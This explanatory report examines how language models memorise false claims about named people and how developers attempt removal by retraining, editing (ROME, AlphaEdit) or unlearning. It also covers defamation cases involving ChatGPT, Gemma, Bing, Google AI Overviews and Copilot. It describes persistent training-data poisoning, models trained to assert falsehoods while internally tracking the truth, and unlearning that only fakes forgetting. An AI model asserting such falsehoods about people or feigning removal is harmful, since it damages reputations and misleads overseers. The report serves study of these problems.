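The score measures how much more probable a sentence is with the real name than with a lookalike. In a made-up example, "Jane Doe's profession is biologist" has an NLL of 30, and the lookalike versions average 34, which gives a score of 4. If the same sentence with "nurse" has an NLL of 29, and its lookalike versions average 29.5, the score is 0.5. The "nurse" sentence is slightly more probable, but "biologist" is the value the model associates with Jane Doe.

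The model passes a wording if the true value scores highest. Staufer used 11 wordings for each fact and counted the fact as memorised only if the true value scored highest in all of them. The method also measures strength by comparing the top value's lead over the runner-up with the typical gap between candidates, in standard deviations.

The experiment covered 15 models, with between 410 million and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and 200 people, half with a large presence on the web and half with a small one. It tested five properties: occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship. Every model did better on the well-known people. LLaMA 3.1-8B, for instance, had memorised 38.8 percent of the facts about them and 22.4 percent of those about the lesser-known group. The results for lesser-known people show that size matters less than one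 might expect:

| Model | Facts memorised about lesser-known people | People with no facts memorised, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 31 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 11.7% | 7 |
| Pythia-12B | 9.5% | 17 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.7% | 12 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 18.3% | 9 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 13.5% | 23 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 6.9% | 46 |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 22.4% | 3 |
| LLaMA 3.1-70B | 18.7% | 5 |

The share was lowest in the smallest model and stopped rising reliably beyond a few billion parameters, but strength kept rising, from 2.73 in the smallest Pythia model to 3.77 in the largest LLaMA. Staufer interprets this to mean that larger models don't necessarily memorise more facts but encode them with greater certainty. If the same is true of errors, a larger model would repeat a false claim more consistently.

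The results also depend heavily on how strict the test is. If a fact counts as memorised when any one of the 11 wordings succeeds, LLaMA 3.1-8B's memorisation rate for well-known people is above 80 percent. This is another reason to test several wordings.

WikiMem tests true facts, and using it to test false ones would take care. One could enter "fraud" under "convicted of" and check whether the model ranks it above 100 other crimes for a given name. But some crime will rank first even for a person the model would never describe as a criminal, so the test would also need a way to score "has no convictions". WikiMem also uses only English prompts and tests people with Wikidata entries, who are better documented than most.

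### What later training leaves in place

False claims can survive the later stages of training, which are meant to make a model helpful and safe. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters from scratch, with false or biased comparisons making up 0.1 percent of the data. The effect was still measurable after both later stages of training. One of the finished chatbots said, without needing a special trigger phrase, that Texas was smaller than California.

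These are old and small models, and 0.1 percent of their data was about 100 million tokens, far more than anyone has written about a typical private person. But training any model to be helpful and harmless involves little that would change its answer about the size of Texas or a mayor's past. Staufer found something similar with true facts. The version of LLaMA 3.1-8B given this later training recalled more about people than the original on every property except sex or gender.

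A model can give a false answer while still representing the truth internally. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen 3.6-27B to assert false facts, then used a probe, which reads a model's internal activity, to score true and false versions of each fact. It subtracted the average score of the false statements from that of the true ones and divided the result by the spread of scores on unrelated prompts. A positive result means the probe still scores the truth higher, whatever the model's answer. How much of this lead remained after training varied from fact to fact, and the models that kept more of it behaved worse in tests of misalignment.

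Churina and colleagues also restored up to 56.8 percent of the overwritten answers by copying part of the original model's internal state into the altered one. Both experiments started with a model that had already learned the correct answers. For a private person, there may be no correct answer to restore, because hardly anyone publishes the fact that, for example, a particular dentist has never been to prison.

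Heavy training on one claim can also make a model mention it when nobody asked about it. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), models trained only on synthetic documents about a made-up fact sometimes mentioned it in answers to distantly related questions, much more often than the original model. Counting only answers to questions about the person would miss these mentions.

### From one version to the next

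A new version of a model can inherit a false claim in several ways. Developers draw on the same large collections of web pages, such as Common Crawl, so an article that misled one model may also be in the next one's training data. They can reuse the example answers from later stages of training. They can also train a new model on the outputs of an older one, which is called distillation. Google used this technique for its Gemma 3 models, according to the model summary *Gemma 3 27B IT*. Or they can train the old weights further, so that the new model starts with everything the old one held.

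The most closely related models make nearly identical mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared a Llama 3.2 model that handles images with the Llama 3.1 text model it was based on. When both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time. *HalluScore* found overlaps of 65.8 percent between two DeepSeek models and 66.8 percent between two versions of Grok 4, one with extra reasoning. The *HalluScore* figures count questions that both models got wrong, even if their wrong answers differed.

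A claim can also disappear between versions. If the developer filters the training data more strictly, the new model may never be trained on the source. Staufer suspects that filtering or the removal of duplicates explains why Mistral-Small-24B, despite its size, had memorised nothing about 46 of the 100 lesser-known people. In a further manual check of five of them, the model produced only generalities, even when given hints from their Wikipedia pages. New training data can also help if accurate articles now outnumber false ones.

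A new model may also decline to answer more often. This lowers the recurrence rate, but the false association can remain in the weights, and a more leading question may still get the model to repeat the claim.

Hood's case shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart from outside. His lawyers wrote to OpenAI on 21 March 2023. Wilding (2024) noted that by February 2024 the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT no longer made the false claim. A better model might have got Hood's role right without a specific fix, or news coverage of his complaint might have reached the training data. According to Hood's account in The Courier, OpenAI corrected his role in the newer version and made the older one return an error message when asked about his past.

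The error message came from a filter, not a change to the weights. A report reproduced by the AI Incident Database found that certain names, of which Hood's was probably the first, made ChatGPT end the conversation, but caused no trouble for developers using OpenAI's models through its API (a direct connection for other software). So the claim may have remained in the older model's weights until OpenAI retired that model.

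Accounts of how the legal dispute ended also differ. Hood said he dropped the case, largely because of the cost. *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case* (Panichi, 2024) reported a quiet settlement and said Hood's lawyer had confirmed that OpenAI agreed to remove the incorrect content.

### Whether another company's chatbot makes the same mistake

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so switching providers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. On the first set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13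 percent.

Having the same developer raised agreement by only 2.2 percentage points on the first set and 6.6 on the second. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when different companies had built them. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

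Later results are more mixed. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 hard science questions. The two companies' models consistently gave some of the same wrong answers, but they shared only 12, and the overlap wasn't statistically significant. In the *HalluScore* tests, GPT-5 usually overlapped with other models by less than 35 percent.

Multiple-choice tests probably overstate how often models give the same wrong answer to open questions, because two models choosing from the same short list will often pick the same option. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) looked at code that models wrote freely in the programming language Rust. Of the modules they invented, 55 percent turned up in more than one model's output, compared with 25 percent of their other inventions. The paper suggests that gaps in the training data lead different models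 to make similar mistakes about modules, while the other errors depend more on context.

None of these studies asked about named people. If the pattern holds for them, different companies' models could well share an error like the reversal of Hood's role, since they may learn from the same articles. They would probably not share an invention like the one about Walters, because little in the question pointed to him.

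One could measure the overlap for a particular person directly with a method from *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). The method samples each model five times on the same question and compares every answer from one model with every answer from the other. If one chatbot calls Hood an offender in all five answers and another does so in three, both answers contain the false claim in 15 of the 25 pairs. With only one answer from each chatbot, finding a match would depend on chance.

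Shared errors also make a second chatbot a poor fact-checker. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake, so it overrated models less accurate than itself.

### Gemma and Senator Blackburn

A company that runs its own chatbot can take a model out of public use by replacing it. But if the company has released the weights for download, anyone with a copy can keep running it, and the copy doesn't change when the company publishes a correction or a better model.

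Google's Gemma models are available in this way. On 30 October 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about Gemma's answer to the question "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?" According to Blackburn (2025), Gemma produced the claim that a state trooper had made accusations against her, including of non-consensual acts, during a 1987 campaign for the Tennessee State Senate. There was no such accusation, and the campaign took place in 1998. The answer also included links to purported news articles as support, but they led to error pages or unrelated stories.

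The next day, Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, Google said that AI Studio was a tool for developers, and that other people had been using Gemma there to ask factual questions, a use it had never intended. Gemma remained available through Google's API.

The weights also stayed in circulation. *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, quotes a second letter in which Blackburn wrote that Google had acknowledged that developers could still use Gemma. She also wrote that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of other applications. She put the number of people who had downloaded Gemma at more than 200 million, though a count of downloads would include repeat downloads by the same person.

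In August 2026, anyone who accepted the licence could still download *gemma-3-27b-it-qat-q4_0-gguf*, a compressed version of Google's Gemma 3 model. The download page showed 429 downloads in the previous month and gave instructions for running the model on a personal computer. Google warns there that the models "are not knowledge bases" and may state things that are wrong or out of date, but someone using an application built on Gemma may never see that warning.

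It isn't clear that Gemma held this claim in its weights. Blackburn's letters report only one answer, given to a leading question, and its wrong year and dead links look like confabulation. Outsiders can't trace the claim to a source either, because the European Open Source AI Index (2025) found no datasheet describing the training data. Blackburn said that Gemini, Google's main chatbot, didn't make the accusation when asked the same question, and she took this as proof that Google knew how to prevent it. Gemini's answer suggests that such accusations are avoidable, but Gemini is a different product, and one answer is weak evidence of how often it would repeat the claim.

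A confabulation may disappear when the provider releases a new version of a model, but in a downloaded copy the probabilities that produced it are fixed. If Gemma made a false accusation in 5 percent of its answers to a question in 2025, an unmodified copy with the same settings will do so at the same rate in 2035.

Open weights make such claims easier to study. Anyone can put Blackburn's question to Gemma a thousand times, try it with other senators' names, or read the model's probabilities directly, as WikiMem does. A developer who finds the claim can also try to edit it out, but this would fix only that developer's copy.

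It is unsettled who would have to act on a correction request. Nolte and colleagues argue that if someone can extract personal data from a model, then downloading, storing or hosting the model counts as processing those data under the GDPR. Each company running a copy of Gemma could then have its own duties to the people whose data the model contains. The data-protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark have taken the opposite view, that language models don't contain personal data.

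## Removing one claim from a trained model

Suppose a chatbot repeatedly generates the false claim that X was convicted of fraud, when X was a witness at the trial. A newspaper could correct the sentence. A search engine only refers to documents stored elsewhere, as Staufer points out, so it could drop the page from its index. A language model contains neither a sentence about X nor a link to one, so a developer has to change how the model computes its answers.

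When the model processes X's name, its early layers turn the name into a long list of numbers that represents X. Later layers multiply this list by large grids of weights, which makes some next words more likely than others. Many weights each make "convicted" slightly more likely, and the same weights also help produce answers about other people.

### Retraining without the data

The most thorough method is to delete the documents that taught the model the claim and train a new model from the beginning. The objective is the ordinary one, with some of the text missing:

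**minimise the average of −log p(next token) over all training text outside the forget set**

Exact unlearning means retraining a model from scratch without the forget set, which is the text it is supposed to forget. The new model has never seen that text, so researchers often judge cheaper methods by how close they come to this result. Nolte and colleagues note that the energy for training a large model can cost several million dollars, so no developer is likely to retrain one for X alone. It's more realistic to delete the documents before training the next model, which the developer was going to pay for anyway.

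The developer also has to know which documents to delete. This is feasible if the claim came from copies of one false article. But the model may instead have mixed up people's roles in accurate articles, as may have happened with Brian Hood. Deleting those articles would also remove the evidence that X was a witness, and a model that has no information about X may produce a different false claim.

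### Editing one fact

Model editing changes a small part of the model and leaves the rest alone. A well-known method called ROME works in three steps.

The developer first looks for the layer that matters most in producing the claim. They scramble the name in "X was convicted of" until the model no longer outputs "fraud", then restore the model's original internal state one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings "fraud" back, that layer is a good candidate.

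ROME then treats a grid of weights W in that layer as a lookup table, which takes in a pattern k for X and returns a result v. It searches for a new v that would make the model describe X as a witness. Finally, it solves for new weights W′:

**minimise ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k = v**

The capital letters stand for the patterns and results from a large sample of other text. The condition forces the new answer for X, and the minimisation changes everything else as little as possible.

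Correcting a claim about X conflicts with leaving other facts unchanged when their patterns overlap. In the simplest version of the calculation, if the pattern for X's business partner overlaps with X's by 0.3 (where 1 means identical), the partner's result moves by 30 percent of the correction meant for X. ROME's sample of other text reduces this spillover but can't eliminate it. A newer method, AlphaEdit, restricts the change to directions that don't alter a set of preserved knowledge.

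### Unlearning

Unlearning trains the model further, partly in reverse. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* gives the standard objective, where q is a question and a is its answer:

**minimise [average of log p(a | q) over the forget set] + λ × [average of −log p(a | q) over the retain set]**

The first part lowers the probability that the model answers "fraud" when asked about X. The second part keeps the probability of correct answers to other questions high, and λ sets the weight of this second part. The gradient difference method uses this formula directly.

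The retain set matters because the forgetting part of training has no natural stopping point. In an example from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), a model trained only to forget got perfect forgetting scores but answered every question, including those about world facts, with "always always always". Negative preference optimization (NPO) is gentler because it pushes less hard as the answer's probability falls further below what the original model gave it.

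Other methods train the model to reply "I don't know" to questions from the forget set, or scramble its internal patterns for that material. These methods all train the model away from an answer without teaching it the correct one, in this case "witness".

### Silence, correction and removal

A developer might want the chatbot to say nothing about the trial, to say that X was a witness, or to be unable to say that X was convicted. A developer who achieves one of these aims can appear to have achieved another. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) argues that people are confused about what unlearning can do for legal compliance because they treat removing data's influence on a model as interchangeable with suppressing the model's outputs.

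A refusal to answer is the easiest sign of removal to fake. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested nine unlearning methods on hazardous biology questions. A model trained to answer "I don't know" often did so, but still scored well when the same questions were multiple choice. In another test, they scrambled the relevant patterns before adding the "I don't know" training. That model declined 63 percent of the questions when first asked, but only 26 percent both then and after a mild follow-up. Their own method, which trains the model's internal state towards the one it has when it refuses, raised the 26 percent to 45 percent, and to 63 percent when they started from a different unlearned model.

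Editing is designed for correction, although *Editing as Unlearning* (2025) points out that a developer can also choose a refusal as the new answer.

Trying to remove a false claim can leave a damaging part of it in the model. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) found that steering a model away from a memorised answer leaves the rest of the association intact, so the model fills the gap with something plausible and wrong. If a developer suppresses only "fraud", the model may still associate X with a conviction and complete "X was convicted of" with "embezzlement", which is no better if X has no convictions.

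### A test on scientific claims

The August 2026 evaluation of scientific claims is the closest available test of removing one claim, although none of its claims concern private people. It used 170 claims from computer science papers, 127 from medical papers and 141 from papers later retracted. The researchers had GPT-5 write eight questions about each claim in four formats, including true/false and multiple choice. They kept the questions that OLMo-3-7B-Instruct could answer and divided them into two sets.

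They then trained OLMo and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to forget the answers in one set and tested both models on both sets. A model that had really lost a claim should also do worse on questions left out of that training. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for the retracted papers after training on the first set. The last two columns show side effects.

| Model and method | Practised questions | Other questions about the same claims | Claims from cited papers | General knowledge (MMLU) |
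|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, before | 88 | 85 | 87 | 59 |
| OLMo, gradient difference | 45 | 78 | 86 | 59 |
| OLMo, NPO with a retain set | 63 | 75 | 69 | 55 |
| Llama, before | 85 | 76 | 84 | 65 |
| Llama, gradient difference | 68 | 75 | 85 | 65 |
| Llama, NPO with a retain set | 33 | 13 | 66 | 51 |

Gradient difference nearly halved OLMo's score on the practised questions but had little effect on the others. The contrast was sharper for the computer science claims, where the score fell from 94 to 58 percent on practised questions and from 89 to 88 percent on the rest. A chatbot treated this way might deny that X was convicted of fraud but still mention the conviction when asked how X's trial ended.

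The last row is an exception to the paper's conclusion that forgetting barely spreads beyond the practised questions. But Llama also lost 14 points of general knowledge, and its 13 percent score is worse than guessing should get on questions with two to four options. It probably learned to avoid the right answers, or to answer badly, rather than losing the information.

The suppression persisted across different answer orders. The researchers tested ten multiple-choice questions with the options in all 24 possible orders. OLMo got 227 of the 240 versions right before unlearning and 114 afterwards. It also gave the target answers less probability on 50 open-ended questions. The researchers report that claims less entrenched in the training data were easier to forget, which is mildly encouraging for private people.

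The tests covered only small models, didn't include editing, and didn't measure changes in answers about people. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) found such changes in a model trained to forget Harry Potter. The effects were mild, but they included giving people the wrong roles, which is the error X wants fixed.

### Edits under realistic questioning

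Earlier tests of editing methods reported success rates of about 96 percent. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 38.5 percent. The researchers took questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had answered wrongly, corrected one answer at a time with each of six methods, and then asked the questions in an ordinary way.

Much of the difference came from how earlier tests had scored answers. At each step of an answer, they gave the model the correct preceding words, a practice called teacher forcing, and they ignored anything beyond the length of the correct answer. Such a test would count "a witness" as correct even if the model would have added "who was later convicted of fraud". One edited model was supposed to answer "April 1st" and continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". In a controlled test on Llama-3-8b, ROME's success rate fell from 78 to 56 percent when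 the researchers let the model finish its answers.

The average was 38.5 percent, but individual methods ranged from 1 to 61 percent. On Llama-3-8b, ROME corrected 69 percent of the wrong answers, and 57 percent when the question was reworded. On an older set of simpler facts, a fine-tuning method reached 92 percent. Single edits had only minor effects on unrelated answers.

Editing works best for a single, well-defined error with a known right answer, in a model that the developer can test before release. X's case fits that description. If one attempt fails, the developer can discard it, return to the original model, and try another method or edit a different layer.

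Editing works less well when a company has many such requests. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, average success fell to about 10 percent and ROME's to 0.1 percent. Making the edits in larger batches didn't solve this, since the best score after 1,000 edits was still below 30 percent.

AlphaEdit works much better for large numbers of edits. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it and two other recent methods to change 1,000 facts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then also asked each edited model to choose between its old answer and the new one. After AlphaEdit, the model gave the new answer to 78 percent of open questions and chose it over the old one 79 percent of the time. With a method called RLEdit, the model mostly learned to recite the new answer. It gave that answer to 73 percent of open questions but chose it over the old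 one only 42 percent of the time, not far above the unedited model's 34 percent.

AlphaEdit also lowered the model's scores on general tests as edits accumulated. When the researchers showed the edited model a passage supporting the old answer, it chose the new one only 6 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the unedited model. A chatbot edited to call X a witness could therefore go back to the accusation after reading one old article.

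Edits are also hard to revise. The researchers replaced the new facts with contradictory ones and then restored the new facts. The AlphaEdit model then chose the new facts 57 percent of the time, down from 79 percent the first time. A developer who gets X's correction wrong would do better to start again from the original weights.

### Related facts and indirect questions

If X was a witness, then X was never sentenced and has no criminal record from the case. A good edit should also change the model's answers about the sentence and the record. Researchers call these consequences ripple effects.

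*The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) explains the usual tests with an edit that gives the musician Prince a different sibling. When asked for the profession of Prince's sibling, the edited model should give the new sibling's profession. It should also name the new sibling when asked for the sibling of "Prince Roger Nelson" or "the founder of Paisley Park Records".

*SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 single edits. AlphaEdit scored 100 percent when questions used another name for the person, and 48 percent on facts about the new answer, such as the new sibling's profession. AlphaEdit and the other two methods all scored zero when the question identified the person only by description, which may partly reflect a very hard test. If the pattern held for X, the edited model would answer correctly when asked about X by full name, but might still report a conviction when asked about "the company's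 former treasurer".

Editing the related facts together helps. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) took this approach and scored 9.4 percent higher, in relative terms, than the next-best method on questions that take two to four steps of reasoning. But the developer has to list the related facts first, and a well-known fact has many. For *ThinkEval* (2025), researchers built 100 chains of questions that lead from Harry Potter back to Hogwarts. A private person's criminal conviction would probably have far fewer related facts.

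Unlearning has a similar weakness, in that a model trained to forget a person can still answer questions that describe the person without giving the name. Two 2024 benchmarks, TOFU (invented authors) and RWKU (real celebrities), tested forgetting mainly with questions that named the person. Maharjan and Liu (2026) left the name out in *ShadowBench*. They trained Qwen3-8B to forget Elon Musk, then described him without naming him and asked which other fact fitted the same person. On questions that the original model had always answered correctly, the unlearned versions still got 58 to 69 percent right, and they named Musk in their written reasoning about 90 percent of the time. For little-known people, the model never wrote the name but still answered 60 to 90 percent of such questions correctly.

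This failure is more serious for privacy than for reputation, because an employer checking on X will type X's name, and unlearning works best on queries that include the name. The model could still repeat the accusation if a journalist asks who was convicted in the case.

### Suppressed claims that come back

A removed claim can return without anyone trying to restore it. One cause is quantization, which stores each weight at lower precision so that the model needs less memory. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, so quantization rounds the original number to one of them.

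Unlearning often changes a model's weights too little to survive quantization, which compresses the model by rounding them. Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, measured the changes in a version of Llama 2 7B. Weights moved by 0.00003 on average, and 83 percent didn't move at all, while the steps between 4-bit values were about 0.27 wide. More than 99.9 percent of the weights rounded to the same value as before, as a weight would if it went from 0.40000 to 0.40003. The compressed "unlearned" model was therefore almost identical to the compressed original. *QUAIL* reports that quantization can restore 80 percent or more of the forgotten knowledge.

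Steps that wide are unusual, but even with a narrower step of 0.01, a change of 0.00003 would alter the stored value of only about 1 weight in 300. Developers can prevent the problem if they plan for it. The methods in *KUDA* (2026) and *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) both still worked when the model was compressed to 4 bits. This matters most for open models such as Gemma, which people often run in compressed form.

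Further training can also bring back a removed claim, even when the new data don't contain it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that the form of the sentences mattered more than their subject. Training on similarly worded questions about other people or things restored forgotten answers, while training on differently worded text about the original people or things didn't. A developer who later trains the model on "What was Y convicted of?" could therefore revive a false claim that X was convicted of a crime. Earlier work had concluded that the topic mattered most, so the cause isn't settled.

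*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested this more directly by training unlearned models on the forgotten material again. Models that had unlearned it through NPO or "I don't know" training recovered it quickly, while a model retrained without the data was the slowest to learn it. This suggests that the unlearned models had kept much of the material.

Tests in a single language can also miss information that the model retains. In *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025), a model that had unlearned facts about made-up people in English still answered in Spanish with one person's correct country of birth. The developer would need to test for the claim about X in several languages and repeat those tests after every round of training or compression.

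### Why confabulation leaves nothing specific to unlearn

All three methods need a target. Retraining needs documents to delete, but no document contained the false claim that Arve Hjalmar Holmen had killed his sons. Editing needs an association to replace. In unlearning, a developer could put the claim in a forget set to make the model less likely to repeat it, but the model's probabilities have to add up to 1, so other answers would become more likely, possibly including accusations of other crimes.

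Suppressing one of the 40 accusations the model might invent about the dentist, each appearing in 0.5 percent of answers, would reduce the share of answers with an accusation from 20 percent to about 19.5 percent. The developer can't list the other 39 in advance, because they exist only as things the model might say.

*LLM Ghostbusters* (2026), a paper on stopping models from inventing software packages, describes a dilemma between aggressive unlearning, which damages the model, and cautious unlearning, which lets it fill the gap with new inventions. One remedy is to train the model to fall back on a reply such as "I'm not sure". This could help the dentist, but it changes how the model answers a whole class of questions and doesn't remove any particular claim about her.

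*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) notes that missing knowledge may call for correction instead. A developer could add the fact that the dentist has no convictions, which might stop most of the accusations. But if other models resemble Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a familiar name switches off the default refusal, adding one true fact about an obscure person could make a model more likely to guess at the rest. None of the editing tests here checked for that.

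## Web pages that search-connected chatbots keep repeating

Web pages that contain a false claim stay online when a developer edits or replaces a chatbot's model. If the chatbot has web search, even a corrected model can repeat the claim after retrieving one old article.

### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose an employer asks a chatbot, "Is the dentist Jane Smith trustworthy?" If the chatbot searches the web, it first turns the question into search queries. "Jane Smith dentist" would probably find her practice's website, while "Jane Smith dentist complaints" would favour pages that could lead the employer to reject her, although the employer never mentioned complaints.

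What happens next depends on the kind of search. In the quick kind that OpenAI offers developers, the model passes on the user's query and answers from the top results. In the slower kind, the model manages the search itself. OpenAI's *Web search* says that reasoning models such as GPT-6 Astra can refine their searches as they read. This could help or harm Smith. A model that finds an old report of a fraud charge might look for the outcome and learn that the court acquitted her. Or it might search for "Jane Smith fraud", find three sites that copied the report, and treat them as independent confirmation.

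The queries go to an index, a search service's stored record of the pages it has visited. If the service hasn't yet visited the page reporting the acquittal, the chatbot can't find it. Even if it has, the report of the charge may rank higher because more sites linked to it. The index also holds pages about other Jane Smiths, and searching by name alone doesn't separate them. OpenAI also lets developers tailor results to a country, region and city, so employers in two cities may get different answers about the same dentist.

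The model then receives text from the results, often only part of each page. AWS's *Web Search* describes a tool from Amazon's cloud business in which a search returns titles, web addresses and short snippets, and a separate fetch returns a saved copy of a page. A snippet might contain "Smith charged with fraud" and leave out the paragraph about the acquittal. If there is no saved copy, the model may return a message saying so, or an answer based on the best information it has, which could be that snippet.

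When the model writes its summary, it can join two people into one or turn an allegation into a finding, even if every page it read was accurate. Finally, it adds links. A link shows that the chatbot found a page, but not that the page supports the sentence next to it.

### How long a correction takes to get through

If the false claim is on a web page, replacing the model may not stop the chatbot from repeating it. The new version sends a similar query, finds the same article and summarises it again, and a competitor's chatbot may do the same. A better model might detect that the article is old, or that other pages contradict it, if such pages exist.

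A correction can work quickly because the chatbot doesn't need retraining. Once the newspaper adds the acquittal to its article and the search service revisits the page, the chatbot can give the right answer the next time someone asks. Google tells website owners that a revisit can take a few days to a few weeks, and that repeated requests won't speed it up. Owners can request a revisit only for pages they manage, so Smith could request one for her practice's website, but only the newspaper could request one for its article.

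Saved copies of web pages can add to the delay. OpenAI's search tool uses the live internet by default but can be set to search only saved content, while AWS's tool uses a snapshot unless the developer changes the setting. Some organisations prefer saved copies for security reasons. OpenAI warns that results from its offline search may not show exactly when it stored a page, so an employer may be unable to tell whether an answer relies on a page saved before the correction. Search services also keep separate indexes, so the claim can disappear from one chatbot weeks before another.

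These delays usually matter less than the time it takes to get the page corrected at all. In the earlier example, a page about the dentist produced 12 exposures a month. A delay of three days after the correction adds about one exposure, and a delay of three weeks adds about eight. Leaving the page uncorrected for five years produces 720. (A search engine can also delist the page, so that it no longer appears in searches for her name, although the page itself stays online.)

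### Accurate pages about someone else

In 2023, Microsoft's search engine Bing combined two men with similar names in one AI-written paragraph. Jeffery Battle is a veteran, businessman and adjunct professor in Maryland. Jeffrey Leon Battle was convicted of trying to join the Taliban shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The paragraph described the professor and then continued, "However, Battle was sentenced". The pages about the professor seem to have been accurate, so correcting a page wouldn't have helped him.

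*New Lawsuit Against Bing Based on Allegedly AI-Hallucinated Libelous Statements*, a post on the American legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, points out that ordinary search results had long listed pages about the two men separately. Its author knew of no other site that connected them. The accusation therefore seems to have originated in Bing's summary, largely through the word "However".

US law generally protects websites from liability for content that someone else supplied. According to the post, this protection probably wouldn't cover Bing, because the false part was the connection Bing added.

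According to the complaint quoted in BCLP's *AI and Your Business Libel Risks*, Bing's summary linked to the Wikipedia page for Jeffrey Leon Battle. Anyone who followed the link could have noticed the different spelling and the middle name.

Battle sued in July 2023, representing himself, and alleged that Microsoft had not promptly fixed the error after he reported it. *Defamation in the AI Age*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, puts his demand at $25 million. Battle had held a Microsoft account since 2003, and the terms of service required him to take disputes to a private arbitrator. According to Microsoft, he accepted an update to those terms in October 2023, after he had sued. In *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland did not rule on the libel claim. It sent the case to arbitration, paused the lawsuit and denied his request for an injunction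 as moot. When Haynes Boone later checked the court record, it found no sign that the arbitration had finished.

Google made a similar mistake about the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac in its AI Overviews, the summaries that often appear above its search results. In December 2025, the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled his concert after reading the false claim that he had convictions related to sexual assault and internet luring. The overview also wrongly placed him on the national sex offender registry. The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025) reported that Google had mixed up his biography with that of another man with the same surname, apparently from Newfoundland and Labrador. According to the Lethbridge Herald (2025), MacIsaac told a reporter that the material came from articles about that man and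 that Google had apologised.

MacIsaac learned of the overview only because the First Nation, which later apologised publicly, confronted him with it. In February 2026 he sued Google in Ontario for $1.5 million, arguing that AI Overviews were defectively designed. *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Ridder, 2026) reports that he ended the lawsuit on 29 July. The notice ending it gives no reason, and no court tested his claims.

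On 28 May 2026, a Munich court held Google directly liable for this kind of error in a case about companies. Google's AI Overviews had linked two local publishers to fraud schemes and subscription traps. According to Newswav's *German court finds Google liable for false AI answers in landmark case*, the overview mixed in information about other, genuinely questionable companies and invented connections that did not appear in any of the sources Google attached. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the theory of liability unusual but the falsehood ordinary.

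The publishers had notified Google on 2 February by lawyer's letter and by email. Google replied that it couldn't process the email, so they also used its online form. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports the court's view that Google could have checked the overview against its sources without contacting anyone. That seems right, and it makes these errors easier for a provider to catch than false claims in the sources themselves, since Google can't readily find out whether a newspaper's accusation is true. The ruling isn't final, and Google said it would appeal.

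When a chatbot confuses two people, the mistake is in its summary and not on a web page, so a new model may tell them apart. But the pages about both people stay online, so every new model could confuse them again.

### A reporter described as a criminal

Martin Bernklau covered trials in the German city of Tübingen for decades, so his name appears on many articles about other people's crimes. In 2024 he typed his name and town into Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to see how his writing was being received. Copilot described him as a child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a swindler of widows, and it gave his real address and phone number. According to heise's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, the descriptions matched defendants in cases he had covered.

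This resembles ChatGPT's error about Brian Hood. Copilot can search the web, though, so its mistake could have come from articles it retrieved, the model's weights or both. As heise notes, supplying the original articles as sources wouldn't correct the error. The articles were accurate, and Copilot may have misread them.

The accusations disappeared after a data-protection official contacted Microsoft. Three days later Copilot was producing the same stories again, according to a television report transcribed by the video platform alugha. Microsoft may have removed something temporary, such as a stored result, and left the articles and the model unchanged. The next search could then have produced the same mix-up.

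The German broadcaster SWR then covered the story, which gave search services a new page about Bernklau. For *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*, a writer at the technology site The Decoder asked Copilot about him. Copilot drew on the SWR report and said that an AI system had falsely labelled him a criminal. Perplexity, another chatbot that searches the web, gave a similar answer. Some of Copilot's links were still irrelevant, including videos of the Nuremberg trials and of a footballer singing the German national anthem.

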